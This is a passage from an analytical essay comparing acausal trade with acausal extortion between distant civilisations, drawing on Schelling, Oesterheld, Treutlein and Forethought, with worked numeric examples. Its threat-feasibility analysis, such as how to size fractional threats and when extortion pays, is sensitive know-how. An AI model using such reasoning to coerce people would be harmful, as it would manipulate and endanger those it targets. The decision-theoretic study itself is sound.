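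The same resources can't carry out several threats if several receivers refuse, so the advantage of threats shrinks as refusals become more common. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest also assume that threateners always carry out the punishments they announce. But the effect doesn't depend on sending messages. A distant sender could hold one stock of resources ready to produce something that many civilisations hate, and all of them might take that threat into account.

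De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci write in *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks* that real legal systems have nevertheless been moving towards rewards. They grant that punishments look more efficient at first glance but argue that rewards can be superior, partly because rewards work better for complex behaviour. Serving another civilisation's aims well, in a region it will never see, is more complex than not stealing.

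### Threats that are less than certain

Schelling's remark that a sender loses nothing by making an oversized threat applies only if the threat is sure to succeed. He also considered threats that might fail, for example because the sender has misjudged the receiver or the receiver is unable to comply. In that case, the sender can reduce its losses from failure by threatening only a chance of punishment.

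In his model, a receiver gets 1 by refusing and escaping punishment, 0 by complying, and −*X* by refusing and being punished. If the chance of punishment is π, refusing is worth (1 − π) − π*X* on average, so the receiver does better to comply if π is above 1/(1 + *X*). The sender should choose a chance just above this, since a higher one makes a failed threat worse for the sender and isn't needed to make the receiver comply.

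Bob saves $1,000 if he refuses and escapes punishment, but punishment leaves him $9,000 worse off than paying. *X* is therefore 9, and Alice needs only a little more than a 10% chance of pressing the button. Her expected cost if he refuses falls from $500 to about $50, and the threat breaks even at a *p* of about 0.05 rather than 0.33. If Bob has his own button, *X* is 10 and Alice needs a chance of about 9%. Her expected cost if he refuses is then about $227, and she breaks even at a *p* of about 0.19 rather than 0.71.

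These figures make threats look far more attractive, but they rest on the assumption that a smaller threat is no more likely to fail. Schelling noted that this is a special assumption. It fits a population of burglars in which some steal for money and respond to any adequate threat, while the others steal for fun and ignore every threat. If burglars instead differ by degrees in how much risk they will take, a lower chance of punishment deters fewer of them.

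A fractional threat needs no message, because a policy can include a chance of punishment or a smaller harm, which are equivalent in Schelling's model. But the receiver has to estimate the chance for itself. If Bob thinks it is 8% rather than just over 10%, he does better to refuse. A distant sender would therefore have to set the chance well above the minimum, which would reduce the advantage of a fractional threat.

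### Threats that cost something even when they succeed

A sender may have to pay for the means of punishment before it knows whether it will need them. *Threats and Promises* (Eaton and Engers, 1994) models a country that tries to stop another from polluting and pays in advance for its ability to punish, much as a state pays for an army. If Alice's button cost $200 to maintain, her original threat would break even at a *p* of about 0.47 rather than 0.33.

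Threats can also be carried out by accident. Schelling's examples are a robber's gun that fires before the victim can hand over the money and a guard dog that bites people who are not trespassing. A distant agent that makes a threat never sees the receiver's choice and has to predict it, so it will sometimes punish a receiver that complied.

Suppose that Alice misreads Bob 10% of the time, both when he would pay and when he would refuse. If he would pay, he still has a 10% chance of losing all $10,000, and she spends an average of $50 on punishing him by mistake. If he would refuse, his chance of losing the money is 90%. Refusing therefore raises his expected loss from punishment by 80% of $10,000, or $8,000, which is still much more than the $1,000 she demands.

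The same errors weaken her promise more. She pays the $600 nine times in ten if Bob would do the favour and one time in ten if he wouldn't. His incentive is therefore 80% of $600, or $480, which is less than the $500 the favour costs him, so he refuses. She would have to promise more than $625 to change his mind. With imperfect prediction, threats and promises differ less in when their senders have to carry them out, but a threat of great harm in exchange for a small demand remains largely effective.

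Promises also cost more when the sender is uncertain about the target's aims. In Eaton and Engers' model, the sender doesn't know whether the target gains a little or a lot from polluting. It can offer a low reward and risk refusal, or offer a high one and risk overpaying. Suppose the least the target would accept is either 200 or 600, and pollution costs the sender 1,000. If they deal only once, the high offer is better for the sender whenever the chance that the target requires 600 is above one half. A target that would have accepted 200 then gets 400 more than it needed.

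But when the two sides deal more than once, threats don't always work better than offers. A target with little to gain from polluting may reject a low reward, or put up with a mild punishment, to make the sender think it has a lot to gain. If the sender can also punish severely, a target with a lot to gain may instead pretend to have little, so that the sender relies on the mild punishment. Eaton and Engers find that no method is always best and that the sender would sometimes do better if it could commit to leaving the target alone. *Economic Rewards versus Economic Sanctions in International Relations* finds that sanctions are at least as good as rewards when the sender knows the target's situation, but that rewards can be better when it doesn't.

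A distant receiver can't bluff in this way, because the sender never sees a first response that could mislead it. The receiver would have to actually be hard to influence. Having no contact therefore removes one reason uncertainty might favour rewards, while the sender still risks offering more than it needs to.

Threats between people who keep dealing with each other have further drawbacks for the sender. Baldwin distinguished a "spill-over effect", in which a threat makes the other side less cooperative on other matters, from a "scar effect", in which it makes future cooperation harder. Neither affects a sender that will never have other dealings with the receiver.

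The comparison assumes that Alice would press the button after a refusal, even though she would then lose $500 and gain nothing. Shavell and Spier (1996), in *Threats without Binding Commitment*, show that a threat can't extract any money if it is costly to carry out and the person making it can't commit to doing so. Communication between people may supply some of the missing commitment. *Credible Threats* (2025) reports an experiment in which only some participants could send messages. Communicated threats changed what people expected and led to more costly punishment, which fits the paper's theory that anger depends on beliefs. Distant agents that can't communicate would need some other source of commitment.

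### When extortion is feasible

*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* defines three ratios. The first, *r*₁, is what the sender gains if the threat succeeds divided by what it loses by carrying the threat out. The second, *r*₂, is what the receiver loses by giving in divided by how much more it would lose if the sender carried out the threat. The third, *t*, is the harm to the receiver divided by the loss to the sender. According to the essay, extortion is likely to work well only if *r*₁ is above 1, *r*₂ is below 1 and *t* is above 1.

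| | *r*₁ | *r*₂ | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's original threat | 2 | 0.11 | 20 |
| The same threat, if Bob retaliates | 0.4 | 0.10 | 4.4 |
| Alice's button costs her $5,000 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 2 |
| Alice demands $9,000 | 18 | 9 | 20 |

We can restate the first two ratios as probabilities. The sender breaks even if *p* is 1/(1 + *r*₁), so if *r*₁ is above 1, the sender gains on average even when the receiver is slightly more likely to refuse than to comply. The receiver should give in if the chance of punishment is above *r*₂/(1 + *r*₂). This threshold is 10% for Alice's original threat, but it rises to 90% if she demands $9,000, which gives Bob good reason to refuse.

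Mutual deterrence in the Cold War shows why one unfavourable ratio may be enough to prevent extortion. A nuclear power could have demanded money from its rival under threat of a bomb, and the rival would have been far better off paying than being bombed. But the rival could have bombed it in return, so *r*₁ was too low.

The conditions are rules of thumb rather than strict limits. If Bob can retaliate, *r*₁ is below 1, but Alice still profits if he gives in more than about 71% of the time. Retaliation also slightly lowers *r*₂, because pressing his own button would leave Bob even worse off. His counterthreat deters Alice only by making his refusal worse for her.

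The condition on *t* is the weakest. If Alice demands money, *t* equals *r*₁(1 + 1/*r*₂), which is above 2 whenever the other two ratios are favourable, so the condition adds nothing. *Credible Commitments* also claims to disprove the common view that a credible threat must hurt the target more than the sender. Schelling's fractional threats suggest why that view is wrong. Suppose Alice's button would cost her $10,000, as much as it costs Bob. A 10% chance of pressing it is still about enough to make Bob pay, and it costs her an average of $1,000 if he refuses, so she profits if *p* is above one half. The meaning of *t* is also unclear for civilisations with different aims. Alice's and Bob's losses can both be measured in dollars, but two agents that value different things may have no common unit. The other two ratios avoid this problem because each compares outcomes for a single agent.

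None of the three ratios depends on communication. A counterthreat can also work without contact, but Bob would have to destroy something in his own region that Alice values. He would also have to act on a prediction that she would carry out her threat, since he would never see whether she had. The counterthreat would deter Alice only if she predicted all this correctly.

### Whether harm is cheaper than benefit

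If Alice can spend $500 either to destroy $10,000 of Bob's money or to give him $500, she can hurt him twenty times as much as she can help him. Many human threats have this advantage over offers because destroying something can take much less time than building it.

A distant sender can act only in its own region, where it can destroy things the receiver values or create things the receiver dislikes. A sender that has no use for its own art or wilderness might give up little by destroying them. But creating something bad takes resources, just as creating something good does. If the receiver cares about suffering, the sender could use the same effort to cause suffering or to relieve it, and there is no general reason why that effort should cause twenty times as much as it could relieve.

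One reply is that harm requires less precision than help. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill published by the research organisation Forethought, considers whether groups with different moral views could reach a very good future through trade. It assumes that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. If so, a sender would need to know the receiver's aims in detail to help it as much as possible, but might need only a rough idea of them to do it serious harm. The essay also allows that some bad things may take far fewer resources to create than any good things that would make up for them.

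This reply is weaker when the promised benefit is simple. In the earlier example of acausal trade, civilisation B could easily relieve a great deal of suffering in its region, and civilisation A didn't require B to build a perfect society there. Harm may well take fewer resources than benefit on average, but without contact the argument for this depends on what receivers value rather than on how easy it is to destroy what others have built.

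### Threats where there is nothing to trade

Alice could buy a favour from Bob for $600, but she couldn't buy $1,000 in cash from him at that price, because trade requires something that the buyer values more than the seller does. She could use a threat to demand the cash, since extortion doesn't have that requirement.

Nothing can pass between distant regions, but a sender can demand that the receiver spend its own resources on the sender's aims. If both sides value extra resources equally and would use them equally well in either region, neither gains from swapping, but either could gain from a successful threat. Forethought suggests that such conflicts may become more common as groups grow richer. Once groups have satisfied the desires that limited wealth can meet, they may care mostly about goals for which every extra unit of resources is worth as much as the last. Two such groups often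 have little to trade unless the same resources can serve both their aims.

The receiver must still have something the sender wants. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* describes a case where Bob has a PhD instead of money, and Alice has a button that would annul it and erase his memory of it. She can hurt him badly, but she can't extort him, because he has nothing to give her. The most effective threats are also harder to find if the receiver hides its values. If the two share many values, carrying out a threat against what the receiver cares about would hurt the sender too. Threats are therefore easiest between agents whose aims differ, although such agents may still have good offers to make.

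A threat also has to reach the receiver. Both sides want the receiver of a promise to understand it, but *Extortion and trade negotiations* points out that a victim of extortion would much rather the extorter could not make credible threats at all. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that possible victims will therefore prepare to make extortion harder, while possible trading partners will prepare to make trade easier.

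A robber can force a passer-by to hear his demand, but a distant receiver gets no message and has to work out the demand for itself. It has a reason to work out good offers and a reason to avoid working out threats. Extortion of this kind therefore depends on a kind of cooperation from the victim, because the sender gains nothing from a threat that it predicts the receiver will never think about.

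The receiver may not know whether it will find a promise or a threat until it looks. A commenter on *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* raises the possibility that threats deter nearly all civilisations from trading acausally. Avoiding the subject would protect these civilisations from some threats, but they would also miss the good offers. Their ignorance also may not last. A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* thinks that acausal trade and extortion between humans and AIs probably don't work, but worries that this reassurance will no longer apply after people develop advanced AI.

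### More to lose than to gain

Even if receivers have more to lose than to gain, we can infer little from that about how often senders will choose threats. If Alice wants a favour that costs Bob $500, threatening him with a guaranteed loss of slightly more than $500 works as well as offering him slightly more than $500. The rest of his $10,000 matters only if she wants to demand more, to allow for errors, or to reduce the chance that she has to press the button.

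It matters much more for the expected value of all offers together. Forethought's essay illustrates this with an example in which one party cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and another doesn't. The second can threaten to mistreat many animals unless the first hands over resources. Whatever the first party does, it will probably see the world as worse than if the second had never existed.

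Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even a small risk of executed threats could cancel much of what different groups gain from compromise. On some moral views, bad things weigh more than good ones. On others, there is a limit to how much value good things can add to the world, but no limit to how much bad things can subtract. Suppose good things can add at most 100 to the value of the world, while each executed threat subtracts 10. Ten executed threats would reduce the value of even the best possible world to zero, and further threats would make it negative. If the limit applies only after subtracting the bad from the good, additional good things can make up for a few executed threats, and a very good future is still likely unless bad things weigh very heavily.

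Harm that takes few resources to cause could have a similar effect. If 1% of all resources went into carrying out threats, each unit of those resources would have to do 99 times as much harm as a unit spent elsewhere does good to cancel the value of the rest. If 10% did, nine times as much harm would be enough.

Forethought's essay notes that even if nobody ever carries out a threat, people with the right moral view could lose most of their resources to extortion, because they may be less willing to threaten others. It is also unclear whether different groups could agree on a stable legal system that would prevent such threats. MacAskill's summary, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, adds that groups might modify or commit themselves to produce what others regard as bad.

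This is a warning about how much harm threats could do, not an estimate of how common they would be. The authors say they have not studied the problem closely and that little has been published on it, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. The groups they describe are in contact and can make demands of one another, but the moral calculation would be the same for threats that distant agents carried out unseen.

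Distance does change what a sender can do, because a distant sender can act only within its own region. If that region is empty, the sender can threaten civilisation A, which cares about suffering, by creating suffering there, but it can't reward A because there is no suffering to remove. It can reward civilisation B, which cares about how interesting the world is, by creating something interesting, but it can't threaten B because there is nothing interesting to destroy.

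## The argument that mutual gain favours good offers

If Alice threatens Bob and he pays, she gains $1,000 and he loses $1,000. If he refuses and she presses the button, they lose $10,500 between them. A trade leaves the two of them with more than they had. The case for expecting good offers starts from this difference, but the difference alone gives Alice no reason to prefer trade, because Bob bears most of the losses from her threat. The argument therefore also needs the premise that agents that reason alike choose alike, so a sender that extorts others should expect others to extort it.

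### Different aims leave room for a deal

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik imagines two movements competing to control the future: deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering of wild animals even if most habitats disappear. Each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, and each has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth 50 to each. But the ecologists may care more about the variety of species and about large animals than about the number of insects. The two sides could therefore agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and to keep some of every species. If each side thinks this is 60% as good as victory, each gets 60 for certain instead of 50 on average.

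Both sides can gain because they care most about different things. Each can give up what matters least to it, which may matter a great deal to the other. Tomasik expects such gains whenever two sets of values are not complete opposites.

Distant civilisations can't fight over each other's regions, so without a deal each would spend everything on its own aims. Both may gain from a deal, because the last resources a civilisation spends on its own aims may achieve little. Oesterheld adds that most resources suit some goals better than others, and that many goals are compatible. For example, the citizens of one society can be both happy and virtuous.

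The argument has exceptions. Tomasik describes an agent that values a happy brain by the square of its size. Half of all available matter *M* would be worth *M*²/4 to this agent, while an even chance of getting all of it would be worth *M*²/2 on average, so the agent would rather gamble than compromise. He thinks such agents are rare. In one of Oesterheld's examples, a queen in one universe wants only paperclips and a king in another wants only staples. Each has a hundred tons of steel, and every ton one ruler spends on the other's aim is a ton less for their own, so they have nothing to trade.

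Tomasik also warns that the terms of a compromise depend on power. A faction with an 80% chance of winning would not accept an equal split with one that has a 20% chance. Even a deal that benefits both sides therefore reflects what each could do without it, so threats can influence the terms.

### What failed threats waste

If Bob complies with probability *p*, Alice's threat costs the two of them a combined $10,500 × (1 − *p*) on average, or $1,050 if *p* is 0.9. Her promise offers him $600 for a favour that is worth $1,000 to her and costs him $500. They gain $500 between them if he accepts, or $450 on average if he accepts with probability 0.9.

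*Factors of extortion scenarios* concludes that, because threats are wasteful, agents on average have an interest in making them less feasible, as long as they don't know whether they will send or receive them. But it also compares this work to a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players, since everyone benefits from it but each agent would rather leave it to others.

Alice's choice has the same structure. When *p* is 0.9, she expects to gain $850 from the threat, and Bob expects to lose $1,900. A world without threats would be richer, but Alice does better by making the threat. The net loss can affect her decision only if that decision is linked to how others treat her.

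### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

Oesterheld's theory of cooperation between distant agents starts from a variant of Hofstadter's game in which each of twenty players either gives $2 to each of the other nineteen or takes $5 for itself. Each player gets $38 if all give and $5 if all take. If the players reason alike, a player that decides to give has evidence that the others will too.

The same reasoning applies to civilisations in a large universe that care about what happens in one another's regions. Oesterheld called this multiverse-wide superrationality, and it later became known as evidential cooperation in large worlds. The literature is small. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists work from 2017 to 2025, some of it done at the Center, but says the topic is not currently one of the Center's research priorities.

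Suppose that a civilisation gives up 100 units of value by helping its partner and gains 300 if its partner helps it. Let *d* be the probability that the partner helps if the civilisation helps, minus the probability that the partner helps if the civilisation doesn't. Helping is worthwhile if 300*d* is more than 100, so *d* must be above one third. If the two make the same choice 80% of the time, *d* is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the civilisation gives up 100 units for an expected 180. If they match only 60% of the time, *d* is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the expected return is only 60.

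This kind of cooperation can work even if the agent that receives help can't return it. Oesterheld illustrates this with a long list of players who don't know their positions on it. Each player either gives $5 to the next player or keeps $2, and nobody can repay the player before them. A player that gives still has evidence that the player before it gave too. Likewise, a powerful civilisation can have a reason to help a weak one, because its choice is evidence about the choices of civilisations that could help it.

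An agent also cannot make an exception for itself. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who decides that the rational policy is to cooperate unless one's name is Dennis, so that everyone else helps him and he alone can defect. The other players have no special interest in Dennis, so if they reason as he does, each makes an exception for itself and nobody cooperates. Oesterheld extends this to exploitation, arguing that if an agent gives up chances to exploit others, it has evidence that similar agents give up chances to exploit it.

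He concludes that all cooperating agents should maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's aims. If each gave extra weight to its own aims, they would all miss some chances to benefit another agent slightly more than they lost themselves. Pretending to cooperate is useless, because no distant partner is watching and the pretence is evidence that others are pretending too.

### Treutlein's bargaining model

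Even agents that want to cooperate have to settle on one of many possible compromises. Treutlein therefore models evidential cooperation as a bargaining problem, although no bargaining takes place. Each player lives in a separate universe. It knows its own type, which consists of its values and circumstances, and has beliefs about how common the other types are. Treutlein assumes that a player's total utility is the sum of what each player contributes to it. This holds for someone who wants to maximise total wellbeing across all universes, but not for someone who cares about average wellbeing.

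When there are many players, what a player does for itself is a negligible part of its total payoff, but its loss from helping others may not be negligible. In the model, players of the same type act alike, so if civilisation A helps B's aims, every other civilisation that shares A's aims does too, and A's aims are served less well in all of their regions. A compromise therefore benefits A only if the expected gain from players of other types outweighs the expected loss from players of its own type.

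Suppose again that each act of help sets back the helper's aims by 100 and advances the other side's by 300. A gains from the exchange if civilisations of B's type are more than a third as common as those of A's type, and B gains if A's type is more than a third as common as B's. If they agree about how common the two types are, both gain as long as neither type is three or more times as common as the other. If A believes that 80% of civilisations share its aims and 20% share B's, it expects to gain 0.2 × 300 = 60 and lose 0.8 × 100 = 80, so it will not take part. No trade is possible if every player is certain that all the others are of its own type.

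Treutlein proves that cooperators must all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities to reach an outcome where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. This supports Oesterheld's conclusion but does not determine the weights. Treutlein and Oesterheld both object to putting everyone's utilities on a common scale and adding them up, because this can leave some agents worse off than if they had not cooperated. In Oesterheld's example, a millionaire and a beggar with different preferences compromise by giving both sets of preferences equal weight. The millionaire then spends half her resources on the beggar's wishes and gets little in return.

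Treutlein prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. Since it follows from a few plausible principles, agents that can't communicate might arrive at it independently.

To show that cooperation can be rational in this setting, Treutlein uses dependency equilibria. A dependency equilibrium is a set of beliefs about how the players' actions are correlated, under which each player does best given what its own action indicates about the others' actions. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium if each player believes the other will probably make the same choice it does. Treutlein shows that any outcome that is better for every player than an ordinary equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. Some set of beliefs would therefore support each such outcome, though real agents might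 not hold those beliefs.

The model doesn't exclude coercion either. The Nash bargaining solution depends on the disagreement point, which is what happens without an agreement. Treutlein considers setting this point at an ordinary equilibrium, where each player pursues its own aims. He also considers a "threat point", where the players choose their no-agreement actions to strengthen their bargaining positions.

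Suppose two agents would get 10 each without a deal and can divide 40 in any way if they make one. With 10 each as the disagreement point, they get 20 each. Now suppose the first agent can threaten an action that would reduce the second's payoff by 30 and its own by 2, and the second has no threat of its own. The disagreement point is then 8 for the first and −20 for the second.

| | First agent | Second agent |
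|---|---|---|
| No deal, no threat | 10 | 10 |
| Deal without threats | 20 | 20 |
| No deal, threat carried out | 8 | −20 |
| Deal under the threat | 34 | 6 |

A deal is now worth 52 more in total than no deal, and the solution gives each agent half of that gain. The second agent ends up with 6, less than the 10 it would have had if the two had ignored each other. Nobody does any harm, and 40 is still the most they could share, so the outcome is efficient but a bad offer for the second agent.

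Treutlein finds that bargaining from the threat point can leave agents worse off than in an ordinary equilibrium, and that the result is still a dependency equilibrium. He regards the choice of disagreement point as an open problem. The existence of mutual gains therefore doesn't settle whether agents will divide them through threats or good offers.

Cooperation between two agents can also leave a third worse off, for example if A and B help each other by creating something that C dislikes. Treutlein shows that in some cases, some group would do better by leaving any compromise that improves on the ordinary equilibrium. In his model, a stable compromise always exists if those who leave expect the remaining agents to choose, from the responses that are efficient for the remaining agents, the one that is worst for those who left.

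### Correlation as a deterrent to extortion

*Factors of extortion scenarios* applies the same reasoning to threats. An agent may believe that deciding to extort someone makes others more likely to extort it. Suppose a civilisation can extort 1,000 from a receiver that is sure to pay, but if it does, its own chance of being extorted by another civilisation rises by *d*.

If the agent would pay 1,000 as a victim, extortion is worth 1,000 − 1,000*d*. This is never negative because *d* can't be more than 1, and the agent would break even if its choice were perfectly correlated with the other sender's. If the agent would refuse and lose 10,000 when the sender carried out the threat, extortion is worth 1,000 − 10,000*d*, which is negative once *d* is above 0.1.

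However, the second calculation assumes that the receiver complies but that the sender would refuse in the receiver's place. If the two reason alike about threats, they are more likely to respond in the same way. We can account for this by giving everyone the same probability *p* of complying and including the 500 that the sender loses by carrying out a threat that fails.

| *p* | Expected gain from extorting | Expected loss as a victim | Extortion stops paying when *d* is above |
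|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | never |
| 0.9 | 850 | 1,900 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 550 | 3,700 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 5,500 | 0.05 |

Correlation deters extortion best when many threats fail, which is also when extortion is least profitable. If every receiver gives in, the transfers cancel out across a population of similar agents, and none of them has a reason to stop making threats. This is a serious gap in the argument, because the case for threats relies on threats that succeed.

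The gap is smaller if the payment costs the receiver more than it benefits the sender. Dollars are worth the same to Alice and Bob, but a distant receiver has to spend its own resources on aims it doesn't share, and may serve those aims poorly. If a payment that costs the receiver 1,000 is worth only 600 to the sender, extortion is no longer profitable once *d* is above 0.6, even if every receiver complies.

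### An agent that will never be a victim

The argument fails for an agent that is sure it will make threats but never receive them. No matter how many similar agents decide to extort, none of them will extort it, so *d* is zero.

An agent with narrow aims may be able to harm others while having little to fear from them. Oesterheld's paperclip queen might be an example. She could threaten to create suffering in her universe unless distant civilisations make paperclips. Those civilisations would otherwise have made none, so they have none to destroy and can't threaten her in return.

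*Factors of extortion scenarios* offers a reply based on updateless reasoning. Before learning its position, an agent was as likely to be threatened as to threaten. If its decisions are correlated enough with other agents' decisions, it might do best to adopt a policy of never extorting anyone. It would then keep to that policy even if it found it could profit from extortion, just as an updateless agent hands over $100 after losing the coin toss.

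If *p* is 0.9 and everyone follows a policy of extortion, an agent would gain 850 as the sender and lose 1,900 as the receiver. An agent equally likely to be either would lose 525 on average, so it would choose a policy of never extorting. It would choose extortion only if it thought it was more than about 69% likely to be the sender. If every receiver complied, an agent with even chances would average zero and have no reason to prefer either policy.

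Another of Oesterheld's examples shows how much an agent may have to give up under such a policy. Two agents will each receive two buttons that control a cake machine. One button sends cake to the agent that presses it, and the second sends 20% more cake to the other agent. One agent likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite taste. Before they know which flavour the machine makes, their best plan is to send all the cake to whoever likes that flavour more. If one unit of vanilla is worth 1 to the strawberry lover, this plan is worth 2.2 to it on average, compared with 1.5 if each agent keeps its own cake. But if the machine makes vanilla, the strawberry lover gets nothing, when it could have had 1 by sending cake to itself.

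An agent that isn't updateless would abandon the plan at that point. Oesterheld shows how this can spread when the players know their positions on the list. The first player has nobody before it, so it keeps its $2. The second foresees this and does the same, and so on down the list. Similarly, a civilisation that meets a much weaker one has a reason to spare it as long as there may be stronger ones that reason as it does. If it learns that it is the strongest, it still has that reason only if it follows an updateless policy.

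It is unclear how far back the updateless reply should go. An agent can work out what policy it would have chosen before a coin landed. The paperclip queen would have to ask what she would have chosen before she had her values, when she had no aims by which to compare policies. Oesterheld notes that one could judge policies from an original position, in which nobody knows what their place in the universe will be, and that this might favour giving equal weight to everyone's aims. But the queen could accept updateless reasoning about coins without agreeing to judge policies from the original position.

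### If the correlation is weak

Oesterheld doesn't expect distant agents to be near-copies. The table shows the results at different values of *d* for the exchange in which an agent gives up 100 and receives 300, and for extortion at a *p* of 0.9. Its values hold if choosing to help and choosing to extort are equally good evidence about what others do.

| *d* | Expected value of helping | Expected value of extorting |
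|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | 850 |
| 0.2 | −40 | 470 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 90 |
| 0.6 | 80 | −290 |
| 0.8 | 140 | −670 |

When the correlation *d* is below one third, only extortion is worthwhile. Between one third and about 0.45, both extortion and helping are, and above that only helping is. With these numbers, a fairly strong correlation is enough to produce trade without threats, but a weak one removes both the reason to help and the reason not to extort. Extortion still works when *d* is zero because the receiver responds to a prediction of the sender's policy, and accurate prediction doesn't require the two to be alike. For the same reason, trade based on prediction could survive at that level, unlike trade based on similarity.

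Oesterheld responds to the objection that correlations are weak by pointing to the large number of agents. In the game with twenty players, giving costs $5 and the other players' gifts are worth up to $38, so giving is worthwhile if it raises each other player's chance of giving by only about 13 percentage points. In a vast universe, even a small effect could matter. If a billion agents each become one percentage point more likely to cooperate, that adds ten million cooperators. It doesn't matter if 99.99% of agents are unaffected and benefit without contributing.

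Treutlein's model limits this answer, because a larger number of civilisations multiplies the losses as well as the gains. Suppose that help is worth three times as much to the recipient as the helper gives up, and that A's decision to help raises the probability of helping by 0.9 among civilisations with A's aims but by only 0.2 among those with B's aims. If the two types are equally common, A's aims lose 90 for every 60 they gain. They would gain overall only if the second figure were above 0.3, a third of the first. Oesterheld's case therefore needs some correlation between agents with different aims, though it can be weaker than the correlation between agents with the same aims. He thinks this is plausible, because agents with almost any goal can use the same way of making decisions. He imagines a version of his game for sadists in which the prizes are hours of torture, and the sadists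 have as much reason to cooperate as anyone else.

The correlation could also be negative, so that helping makes others less likely to help. Oesterheld considers this unlikely, since seeing one agent cooperate normally makes it seem more likely that others do. Choices in a large group also cannot be strongly negatively correlated on average, because the members cannot all do the opposite of one another. Among *n* agents that each either cooperate or defect, the average covariance between two agents' choices can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(*n* − 1)), which is about −0.00025 for 1,000 agents.

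An agent's reasons also affect what its choice shows about others. Oesterheld points out that an agent that acts only for a particular reason learns nothing from its choice about agents that don't share that reason. So if a civilisation refrains from extortion only because it expects its choice to correlate with others' choices, its restraint is no evidence that senders who reject such reasoning will refrain too.

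But an agent that thinks only the causal effects of its choices matter has no reason to attempt acausal extortion, because its policy can't cause a distant receiver to do anything. Senders that attempt it must already accept some influence without causation, so they are more open to the argument from correlation than hostile agents in general. They could still reject it if they believe that receivers predict their policy but that other senders decide independently of them. *Factors of extortion scenarios* raises the possibility that decisions are more strongly correlated in extortion than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the best action in extortion depends directly on what the other side does. That correlation is between a receiver's choice and a sender's, not between the choices of two senders.

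### If values are unknown

An agent that wants to help others has to know what they value. Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that human values are fragile, meaning that a small mistake about them can ruin an attempt to promote them. His example is a future designed by a mind that understands everything people value except their dislike of boredom, and so repeats a single perfect experience forever. Oesterheld replies that such a future would still be far better than one full of suffering.

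He adds that a civilisation doesn't have to help any particular species, as long as it helps some agents that cooperate. An attempt that misses one set of values will probably serve a similar one if the values of different civilisations are spread fairly continuously, but it may help nobody if they form small, isolated clusters. To reduce this risk, he suggests concentrating on values that many agents are likely to share, such as welfare and justice, rather than on local loyalties.

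Suppose that each side has only a chance *g* of understanding the other well enough to help, and that its attempt otherwise achieves nothing. Each side still gives up 100 to help, but its partner's help is now worth 300*g* on average. If *g* is one half, *d* has to be above two thirds for helping to be worthwhile. If *g* is below one third, even perfect correlation isn't enough.

A threat of 10,000 for a payment of 1,000 has much more room for error. If the receiver thinks there is a chance *g* that the threatened harm would affect something it values, it does better to pay whenever *g* is above 0.1. Raising *g* may also be easier for the sender than for a trader, if serious harm takes less detailed knowledge than help. But the receiver has to know what the sender wants before it can pay, and if it has only a chance *g* of getting this right, the sender's expected gain falls to 1,000*g*.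 Not knowing what receivers value therefore weakens trades more than threats, but not knowing what senders want weakens both alike.

Focusing on widely shared values affects threats differently. A threat against something that many agents value puts pressure on more receivers at once. Carrying it out would also do more damage, which further deters any sender that shares those values or expects similar agents to make similar threats.

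### The double decrease

Doubt about whether partners exist reduces trade in two ways. A partner that may not exist is less likely to provide help, and an agent that expects less help also gives less. Stuart Armstrong calls this the "double decrease". It explains why halving the probability that a partner exists cut the gain to about a quarter in one version of Treutlein's model.

Suppose an agent must give up *x*²/200 units of benefit to give its partner *x* units, so each further unit requires giving up more than the one before. If both sides are certain to exist and make the same choice, each does best to give 100 units. Each then gives up 50 units and receives 100, for a net gain of 50. If each thinks the other exists with probability *q*, each does best to give only 100*q* units. Each then gives up 50*q*² units and expects to receive 100*q*², for an expected net gain of 50*q*².

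A threat depends on *q* differently. The receiver gives up 1,000 to avoid a harm of 10,000 as long as the sender's chance of existing is above 0.1. Above that level, a lower *q* reduces only the chance that a receiver exists, not the amount it gives up.

| *q* | Net gain from trade | Share of full gain | Sender's gain from a receiver that pays | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100% | 1,000 | 100% |
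| 0.5 | 12.5 | 25% | 500 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 4% | 200 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.25% | 0 | 0% |

Moderate doubt therefore favours threats over trades, but severe doubt favours trades, because the threat stops working altogether while a little trade remains. A sender could respond by threatening more harm, which requires no extra resources if the receiver is sure to comply.

Failed threats change the comparison. A sender that predicts a refusal has to carry out the threat without knowing whether the receiver exists, so it loses the full execution cost of 500 even if there is no receiver. It gains 1,000 only if the receiver exists and complies. If *q* is the probability that the receiver exists, the threat breaks even at a compliance probability of 1/(1 + 2*q*), which is one third when *q* is 1, one half when *q* is 0.5 and about 0.71 when *q* is 0.2. Threatening more harm would usually raise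 the execution cost, and therefore the break-even probability.

Trade also suffers more than threats do when agents drop out of a large network. A project that serves several agents' aims becomes less worthwhile with each agent that disappears, so the rest contribute less. A threat needs only one sender and one receiver, so losing other agents doesn't weaken it. Conversely, trade benefits more when agents become more certain of one another. In this example, raising *q* from 0.5 to 1 quadruples the gain from trade but only doubles the gain from a threat that is sure to succeed.

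## What an agent with opposed aims can offer

Hostile agents differ in why they would harm the receiver. An indifferent agent has nothing against the receiver but would harm it for gain, as Alice would harm Bob. A rival's aims conflict with the receiver's on some matters but not others. A spiteful agent values the receiver's loss for its own sake. Any of them can make a good offer unless its aims are the exact opposite of the receiver's. But they would do different things by default, so the same demand may be a bad offer from one and a good offer from another.

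### Indifferent agents and rivals

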